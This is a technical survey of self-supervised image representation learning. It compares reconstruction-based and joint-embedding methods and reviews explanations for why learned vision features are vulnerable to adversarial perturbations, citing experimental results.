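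*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that learning to remove noise from images, a task closely related to filling in masked patches, makes the features stable. Suppose a second decoder g′ could recover the clean image x from f(x). The loss then compares g(f(x̃)) with g′(f(x)), so training brings the features of the damaged and clean images closer together. But the loss compares them only after decoding, so the features may still differ, as Rifai and colleagues objected in 2011.

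### Matching representations

Joint-embedding training removes the decoder. The program makes two views of an image, x₁ and x₂, by random cropping, recolouring or masking, for example. In a simple version of the objective, training should

minimise the average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² subject to: average of f(x₁)f(x₁)ᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix. Without the constraint, an encoder that gives every image the same vector has a loss of zero. This failure is called collapse. The constraint rules it out for two or more features, because each feature must have an average square of 1 while the product of any two must average zero.

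*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes how different methods prevent collapse. SimCLR and MoCo push the representations of different images apart. Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce the correlation between features, and BYOL and DINO treat the two views asymmetrically. *LeJEPA* (2025) instead pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

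LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the representation of one view must be predictable from that of another. The image version, I-JEPA, predicts the representations of hidden blocks from the visible part. Asymmetry alone may not prevent collapse for every kind of data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that a text encoder can lower its loss by giving different plausible completions nearly the same representation, which removes distinctions it should keep.

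If the two views differ only by small Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel, the linear approximation gives

average of ‖f(x + ε₁) − f(x + ε₂)‖² ≈ 2σ²‖J_f(x)‖²

The right-hand side is the contractive penalty of 2011, with the constraint against collapse replacing the reconstruction error. If the views differ by small shifts instead, the loss penalises only the derivatives along those shifts, much like tangent propagation in 1992. In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) apply a JEPA to gene activity in single cells. They note as a drawback that matching views mainly constrains the encoder in the directions in which the views differ, and leaves its sensitivity to other small changes largely undetermined.

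### Why reconstruction can favour the wrong features

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that pixel losses direct an encoder towards the wrong information in the image. Balestriero and LeCun projected the photographs of TinyImagenet onto either the directions in which pixels vary most or those in which they vary least, then trained and tested a classifier on each version. Accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which hold 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which hold only 20%.

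An autoencoder learns the high-variance directions first, since they reduce the error most. It may need very long training to learn the other directions, and the reconstruction error hardly shows whether it has learned them. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Balestriero and LeCun found autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose features gave classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%.

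They then worked out what noise changes when the encoder, decoder and classifier are all linear. If the data have variance λ along a direction and the noise has variance a, a representation that includes this direction lowers the squared error by

λ²/(λ + a)

Gaussian noise has the same a in every direction, so directions with larger λ still come first. The encoder keeps the same directions as it would without noise, and the classifier can undo any rescaling, so Gaussian noise does not affect accuracy in this setting.

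A small example illustrates the 2008 redundancy argument by showing how masking can change what an autoencoder records. Suppose an image has three pixels and the representation is a single number. Pixel A varies independently with variance 2.4, while B and C always equal each other and have variance 1. Without masking, recording A lowers the error by 2.4 and recording the shared value of B and C lowers it by 2, so the autoencoder records A. If training masks each pixel half the time, recording A lowers the error by only 1.2, because A can't be inferred from the other pixels when it is masked. Recording the sum of B and C lowers the error by 1.33, so the autoencoder records that sum instead.

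The benefit of masking depends on the data and the size of the mask. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that masking makes reconstruction more useful for classifying CIFAR-100 photographs, but that masking patches larger than one pixel makes reconstruction less useful for classifying a set of handwritten Arabic digits.

### The digit results of 2008 and 2011

Reconstruction can learn the wrong features for classification, but it worked well on digits because the strokes in MNIST account for most of the variation between pixels and also determine the label. Balestriero and LeCun found that the two tasks agree closely for images without a background, even when the representation is a fifth of the size of the input.

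The older results on photographs fit the argument too. In 2008, masking helped most on digits with photographic backgrounds, and in the 2011 comparison on grey-scale CIFAR-10, masking lowered the error far more than Gaussian noise did.

But on MNIST, Gaussian noise helped more than masking. The contractive autoencoder is an even clearer exception, because its penalty is just weight decay for a linear encoder, yet it gave the lowest error on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These results came from non-linear networks that Rifai and colleagues fine-tuned with labels. The MNIST networks also had more hidden units than inputs. A linear encoder that wide could keep every direction, so noise could not change which ones it kept. The theorem shows that Gaussian noise cannot change which directions a narrow linear encoder keeps, but this doesn't mean such noise is useless in a deep network.

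### When joint embedding does better

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues compare the two approaches in linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025). They assume that the useful features lie in some directions and irrelevant Gaussian variation in others. The alterations that create the views are also Gaussian, and part of them can imitate the irrelevant variation. They count a method as successful if, with unlimited data, it learns the same encoder as it would without the irrelevant variation.

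When the data and the alterations vary along the same set of directions, reconstruction and joint embedding each rank those directions and keep the top ones. Let λ again be the variance of the data along a direction and a the variance of the alterations. Reconstruction ranks by λ²/(λ + a), which favours directions along which the data varies a lot. Joint embedding ranks by λ/(λ + a), which favours directions along which the alterations are small relative to the data's natural variation.

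For example, suppose a useful direction has variance 1 and an irrelevant background direction has variance 100, and the alterations change the useful direction with variance 0.1. Joint embedding favors the useful direction once the alterations change the background with a variance above 10, while reconstruction requires a variance above 10,900. If the background variance is only 0.01, reconstruction favors the useful direction even when the alterations leave the background unchanged. Joint embedding still needs alterations with a variance above 0.001 in the background direction. Below that, it favors the background because the background is nearly the same in both views.

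So reconstruction is safer when irrelevant variation is weak, and joint embedding is safer when it is strong. This also fits the results on digits with random backgrounds, where denoising and contractive autoencoders did much worse than the deep belief network. With enough data, supervised learning does not need alterations that match the irrelevant variation, because the labels show what to ignore.

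Van Assel and colleagues confirmed the predictions using linear models on MNIST with added noise. They then trained linear classifiers on the features of deep networks, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the mildest and the most severe version of each corruption.

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
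| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

The masked autoencoder lost about a quarter of its accuracy on average, roughly twice as much as the joint-embedding models. However, testing with a linear classifier puts the masked autoencoder at a disadvantage because its features benefit so much from fine-tuning. BYOL also used a different architecture from the other two models.

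*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* also finds that, in deep linear networks, a JEPA can favour different features from a masked autoencoder during training, even in a setting where both learn similar representations.

### Singular values as a measure of density

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Gaussian Embeddings* that when an encoder prevents collapse by spreading its representations out evenly, it also has to learn the density of its training data as a side effect.

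Suppose 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% between 1 and 2. An encoder that spreads them evenly over an interval of length 1 needs a slope of 0.9 in the first part and 0.1 in the second, so its slope equals the density. With more dimensions, the product of the Jacobian's singular values takes the place of the slope, because it measures how much the encoder enlarges a small volume. Its logarithm is the JEPA-SCORE:

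JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σₖ log σₖ(J_f(x))

where σₖ are the nonzero singular values. A higher score means a more probable input. The argument applies to Gaussian representations because, in many dimensions, nearly all points of a Gaussian with equal variances lie close to a sphere and cover it evenly.

The formula is exact up to a constant if no two inputs share a representation. Joint-embedding training is designed to give some inputs the same representation, so Balestriero and colleagues treat each input as an altered version of some original image. If training reaches the minimum of the loss, the score then estimates the density of the original images.

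On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. No one knows the true density of photographs, so the evidence for them is indirect. DINOv2, I-JEPA and MetaCLIP largely agreed on the most and least typical images of an ImageNet class, and pictures of galaxies scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) used the score to steer a diffusion model towards rare images. The lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images included many of ostriches and stealth aircraft.

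Real representations are only roughly Gaussian, but *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) suggests that this may matter little for ranking images. In a generative model that computes densities explicitly, the ranking of CIFAR-10 images correlated at 0.9975 with the Jacobian term and only 0.588 with the Gaussian term. Karin and colleagues are more cautious about gene data, which break several of the theorem's assumptions, and use the score only to compare cells of the same type.

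In 2011, Rifai and colleagues also used the encoder's singular values to study the data, but they counted the large ones to estimate the manifold's dimension. They wanted the representation of a probable input to change little when the input changed slightly, whereas the JEPA-SCORE is highest where the encoder enlarges small volumes most. A single encoder could do both by responding weakly to changes perpendicular to the manifold and, where the data are dense, strongly to changes along it.

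The two measures also weight singular values differently. An encoder with singular values 2 and 0.1 has the same JEPA-SCORE as one with 1 and 0.2, because both products are 0.2, but their contractive penalties are 4.01 and 1.04. The largest singular value, which limits how much a small perturbation can change the features, is twice as large in the first encoder, so the score is a poor guide to robustness.

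### Robustness to chosen perturbations

You et al. tested whether learning to remove noise protects a classifier. In their noisy image modeling, the encoder and decoder of a masked autoencoder learn to remove Gaussian noise, with an average standard deviation of 75 on the 0–255 pixel scale, instead of filling in patches. After they fine-tuned the encoder as an ImageNet classifier, its accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of at most 4 on the same scale, was 0.00%, the same as for ordinary masking. Fine-tuning may have removed some of the encoder's stability, so the result applies to the finished classifier rather than to the pretrained features.

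They also kept the decoder and used it with the encoder to purify images, adding noise and then removing it as DiffPure does. The purified images go to a separate classifier that they fine-tuned on denoised images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Pretraining | Defence | Clean | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | None | 83.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
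| Masking | Hide and refill 75% of patches | 44.96 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| Noise | None | 82.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Noise | Denoise, noise level 70 | 78.68 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Noise | Denoise, noise level 140 | 70.69 | 39.82 | 33.70 |
| Masking | Adversarial training | 69.67 | 39.65 | 34.56 |

Nearly all the protection came from the noise and the decoder at test time. At the higher noise level, the defence roughly matched adversarial training, but the random noise makes the comparison uncertain. Lee and Kim's averaged attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did, and a similar attack might lower these figures too.

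Joint-embedding features are sometimes a little harder to attack than supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven joint-embedding encoders with a supervised ResNet-50 of the same size, keeping each encoder fixed and training only the layers on top. The ImageNet columns show accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show standard scores for labelling every pixel and for finding people in photographs.

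| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Pixel labelling, attacked | Finding people, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
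| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 19.3 | 13.1 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet, but three of the seven had lower accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. The ImageNet scores under attack are averages that include attacks that use one perturbation for all images, which are weaker than attacks tailored to each image, so the scores can't be compared with AutoAttack results. The advantage also narrowed considerably when they fine-tuned the whole network for other classification tasks.

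Training details made a large difference. All three versions of MoCo are contrastive methods, but the first lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the extra layers that later versions add on top of the encoder during training. Other settings also changed between versions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

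Results on medical images are less favourable. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four JEPA encoders on chest X-rays with random corruptions and with attacks that use only the model's outputs. The cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations fell as low as 0.33. The AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks an image with a disease above one without it, fell by up to 0.12. Some of the perturbations were large, changing pixel values by up to a fifth of their range, so these results provide little evidence about barely visible perturbations.

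Mansur and colleagues then left the encoders fixed and retrained a small network on top with both clean and perturbed images. This recovered up to 0.10 of AUROC and raised the similarity at the small network's output above 0.97 in nearly every case. But the training used the same kinds of perturbation as the test, so other kinds might still affect the network's output.

They also tried to gain robustness without perturbed training images, by replacing each local feature vector with the nearest of 128 learned vectors. This should remove any change too small to alter which vector is nearest, but performance under distortion got worse for all four encoders. One possible reason is that their design adds the original features back after the replacement, along with any changes the perturbation made to them.

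## Explanations of why learned features are brittle

Encoders pretrained to remove noise were still easy to fool after fine-tuning, and the Deep Contractive Network's penalty helped only modestly. Whether a better penalty could do much more depends on what causes the brittleness. One cause is features that are predictive but not robust, and removing them lowers accuracy. Other explanations attribute brittleness to the training procedure, the width of the representation or the size of the input. Each explanation implies something different about what denoising and contraction can achieve.

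### Directions that training never touches

A linear unit with 784 inputs and output w·x can decide between two classes by the sign of its output. If every training example is either (28, 0, …, 0) or (−28, 0, …, 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x, so it is zero for every weight except the first. The other 783 weights keep their random initial values, however long training lasts.

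A standard initialization scheme gives each weight a variance of 1/784, so the untrained weights have a combined length of about 1. If training stops when the output for (28, 0, …, 0) is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95% for the correct class, the trained weight is 0.107. An attacker can then change the predicted label by leaving the first input alone and moving the others an L2 distance of just over 3 in the direction opposite the untrained weights. The nearest example of the other class is 56 away, so the decision boundary could have been 28 away from both examples.

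Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in networks with a hidden layer. Their data lie in a linear subspace of a d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ directions without any variation. Gradient descent trains the first layer, while the second keeps its initial weights. If k of the m hidden units are active at a data point, then with high probability the off-subspace part of the output's gradient has a length of at least

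√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and 90% of the directions unused, this is 0.47. They also prove that a single direction works for every data point, forwards for one class and backwards for the other, although the distance varies. This proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units.

If untouched directions are the problem, denoising and contraction are good remedies. For the linear unit, noise in every input adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², so each training step shrinks the unused weights by a constant factor, and fitting the data doesn't restore them. Melamed and colleagues prove this for weight decay. With step size η and decay strength λ, their upper limit on the off-subspace gradient is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ after T steps. If ηλ is 0.001, the limit falls to 0.7% of its initial value after 5,000 steps. Smaller initial weights have the same effect.

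In experiments with three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights meant that attacks needed larger perturbations if they could leave the 32-dimensional subspace. Attacks confined to the subspace were almost as easy as with larger initial weights. This matches Yuezhang and Wei's finding that diffusion purifiers compress off-manifold changes and largely preserve on-manifold ones.

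Real images satisfy the assumption only roughly. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions hold 95% of the variance, but the rest hold 5%, so the weights along them still receive gradients. Low-variance directions can also help predict the label, as Balestriero and LeCun found with TinyImagenet. A network then has large weights in those directions because they reduce the loss, and a penalty that shrinks them lowers accuracy. The proofs cover only flat subspaces, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

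### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. They built a dataset by using a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate letters from 1,000 fonts by known amounts. Because the program defines the manifold, they could search for the point on it nearest to an adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found a similar result for handwritten characters, using an approximate manifold.

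This supports the untouched-directions account less than it seems to. The search kept the font and letter fixed, so the manifold around an image had only six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. A random perturbation would have about 9% of its length along those six dimensions, so it would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images, they used generative models, each trained on one class, and changed the code from which the model produces an image. These examples were much harder to find, but they existed in every dataset. One change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. Untouched directions therefore can't be the only source of adversarial examples.

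As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. Their classifiers also used weight decay, a mild version of Melamed and colleagues' remedy, but this did not prevent ordinary attacks.

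A contractive penalty should do little against on-manifold adversarial examples, because the encoder has to stay sensitive along the manifold for the decoder to reconstruct the input. Making the classifier insensitive to movement along the manifold should help more. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples lowered the test error, especially with few training images, but the benefit mostly vanished on pictures of clothing, where the generative model approximated the data poorly. The manifold tangent classifier had achieved a similar gain in 2011.

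### Merged features

A network can also be fragile in directions in which the data vary. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes that each consist of several clusters. The k cluster centres across both classes are at right angles to one another and at distance √d from the origin, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. The paper proves that gradient descent from small initial weights points every hidden unit for a class towards the average of that class's centres, so no unit specialises in one cluster.

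To see why this is fragile, suppose d = 3,072 and k = 10, with five clusters in each class and no noise. The averaged network adds up how far x extends along each class's five centres and compares the two totals. An attacker can subtract from x a tenth of each centre in the correct class and add a tenth of each centre in the other. In units of d, the correct class's total falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other's rises from 0 to 0.5, so they tie. This perturbation has length √(d/k), or 17.5. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand any change shorter than 39.2, half the distance between two centres. That is 2.2 times the length of the attacker's perturbation, and with 1,000 clusters it would be 22 times.

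The paper's remedy is to train the network on finer labels. If it learns to predict the cluster, and its predictions are then combined into two classes, each unit aligns with a single centre and the robust distance is again of order √d. This result also depends on gradient descent finding the robust solution, since Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly and is still fragile.

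They tested the idea by training networks to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, and CIFAR-10 images as belonging to the first five classes or the last five. Networks trained with all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on these two-class tasks than networks trained with two. But ten labels are not enough to make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust, as Ilyas and colleagues found with ordinary networks. The networks may still have merged finer features within each class, such as different breeds of dog, but the experiments do not test this. The theory also assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which is far larger than in these datasets.

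A gradient penalty on the whole classifier should discourage merging features. In the example, if the averaged network and a network with separate features both output 1 at a cluster centre, the squared length of the gradient there is about five times as large for the averaged network. Reconstruction should also help, because the pixels act as very fine labels. An averaged feature has the same value for all five clusters, so a decoder could not use it to output the correct centre.

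There is little evidence for this prediction. Gradient penalties make classifiers more robust, but that doesn't show that they separate features. Denoising pretraining is a closer test of the reconstruction argument, and it did not protect the classifier that You and colleagues fine-tuned. This result counts against denoising as a complete defence, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because fine-tuning with class labels could have merged the features again.

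### More concepts than dimensions

A third possibility is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Research on superposition starts from the idea that a concept, such as "has fur", corresponds to a direction in the representation. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than n concepts, some of their directions must overlap, which is tolerable if only a few concepts are present in any one input.

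If concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the representation is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off concept j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

Overlaps between concepts add interference to the reading for each one. With 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the overlaps cannot all be smaller than about 0.1. Suppose they are all 0.1 in size, each concept has its own input, and an attacker can change every input by 0.05. Without overlaps, the attacker could shift the reading for one concept by 0.05. With them, the other 99 inputs add 99 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.495, for a total shift of 0.545.

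Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small autoencoders with tied weights that compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When fewer inputs are active at a time, training packs more concepts into the hidden layer, which increases superposition. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where concepts formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks, the robust one had half the average overlap between concepts.

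In ResNet-18, a real network, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks better than those of an ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active sparse features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the superposition account, but robust networks may be easier to reconstruct because they have discarded non-robust features. Less superposition would then be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

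Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class. The correct label is the class with the most evidence, so it is always known, even after a perturbation. When the network had fewer hidden units than classes, the attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The attacks produced no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when there were as many hidden units as classes.

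The close match is unsurprising, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is its gradient. The second result also follows partly from the setup, since a network with enough hidden units can compute the labelling rule exactly. The transfer result is more informative. Perturbations computed for one network fooled another 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when strong correlations between inputs had forced both networks to learn nearly the same arrangement of directions.

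Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They compared each perturbation's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. So interference in the last layer explains the pattern of an attack well when the classes share very few dimensions, but poorly when each can have its own. Interference in earlier layers could still matter. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

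Under this account, a contractive or denoising penalty could either reduce or increase interference. In a linear autoencoder, input noise penalises the sum of the squared Jacobian entries, which include the overlaps between concepts. This sum is 200 when the network stores all 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, and 50 when it keeps only 50 concepts at right angles to each other. Noise should therefore make the network drop concepts, which reduces interference. But a classifier cannot drop any of its classes, so a penalty that leaves it with fewer sensitive directions may crowd the classes together.

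Weight decay seems to have this second effect. When Stevinson and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in vision transformers without a narrow layer, the number of principal components holding 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This need not conflict with Melamed and colleagues' advice to use weight decay, because the correlation describes which classes a perturbation affects, not how large the perturbation has to be. Stronger weight decay could both remove untouched directions and increase interference, so overall robustness could rise or fall.

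### Large inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how networks are initialised. At the usual initial scale, the absolute weights of a unit with n inputs add up to about 0.8√n. An attacker who can change every colour value by 8/255 can therefore shift the unit's output by 1.4 for a 32 × 32 pixel image and by 11 for a 256 × 256 one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth with √n holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional.

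They argue that the images do not cause the vulnerability, since a sharper photograph should be easier to classify. To support this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, which made the trained networks more vulnerable but no less accurate. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels wide turns each pixel into 64 copies, and a network could have avoided the extra vulnerability by giving each copy one sixty-fourth of the original weight.

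Melamed and colleagues' mechanism may explain why training did not find that solution. The enlarged images fill only 3,072 of 196,608 dimensions, because all copies of a pixel have the same value. In a fully connected first layer, weights that respond to differences between the copies would receive no gradient and keep their initial values. The networks in the experiment were convolutional, so the argument applies to them only loosely. Copying also doesn't fully explain the vulnerability, because it grew with image size in much the same way on real photographs at different resolutions.

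If large initial gradients are the cause, a penalty on the gradient should remove the dependence on image size. Adversarial training, which is nearly equivalent to such a penalty for small perturbations, removed that dependence when it was strong enough, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. On the photographs, adversarial training at full resolution also gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than shrinking the images first. This is the clearest experimental support for any of the predictions, but the test perturbations were at most 0.08% of the pixel range.

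For a linear classifier on top of a linear projection, Steunou and colleagues prove that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the label if the classifier's margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the pixels to the score. Sparse projections, which use fewer inputs per unit, also tend to reduce that sum.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also react too little to changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values and can recover the image exactly from that list. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Its error was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18.

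Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with all the other output values from a second image, then ran an invertible network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. A gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the weakness isn't specific to invertible networks.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes brittleness to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few patterns are enough to predict the labels, the loss does little to make the network use the other evidence in the image. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the network outputs that are not used as class scores, and to train the network to make this second classifier fail. Information about the class then has to move into the class scores.

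The experiment also shows that a reconstruction term cannot prevent excessive invariance in a classifier. The invertible network reconstructs every image perfectly, yet its decisions depend on little of what a person sees. Good reconstruction ensures only that the representation contains the information. A contractive autoencoder does not fully ensure even this, because its encoder can discard details that cover few pixels, such as the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8.

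Defences against small perturbations can make brittleness worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere within a chosen distance of an image. If that region contains an image of a different class, the classifier gets that image wrong. A better measure of distance would avoid this problem, but they prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task.

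They tested this on MNIST by changing digits until people saw a different digit. An automatic method found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. They made some other examples by hand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people's label changed.

| Largest change per pixel | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
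| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

Changing each pixel by at most 0.4 can dim a white stroke to 0.6, brighten the black around it to 0.4, and draw a new stroke of brightness 0.4 on black elsewhere. The new stroke then differs from its background by 0.4, while the old one differs by only 0.2.

One network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 agreed with people on only 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for these images. More robust networks generally disagreed with people more often, and even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same pattern.

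Denoising and contractive penalties carry the same risk, although they set no explicit radius. The best linear denoiser removes more than half of any variation with less variance than the noise, even if that variation determines the label. Stronger noise or a larger penalty should therefore make a representation less sensitive to both harmless and meaningful changes.

The conflict is less pressing for photographs, because classifiers are robust only to much smaller changes in them. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19, while the certified ImageNet results reported for randomized smoothing reach only a radius of about 3. Subtler class changes could need far less than 19, so the safe radius for photographs is unknown. For both kinds of failure, Tramèr and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which specifies the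 changes a classifier should ignore instead of treating all changes of the same size alike.
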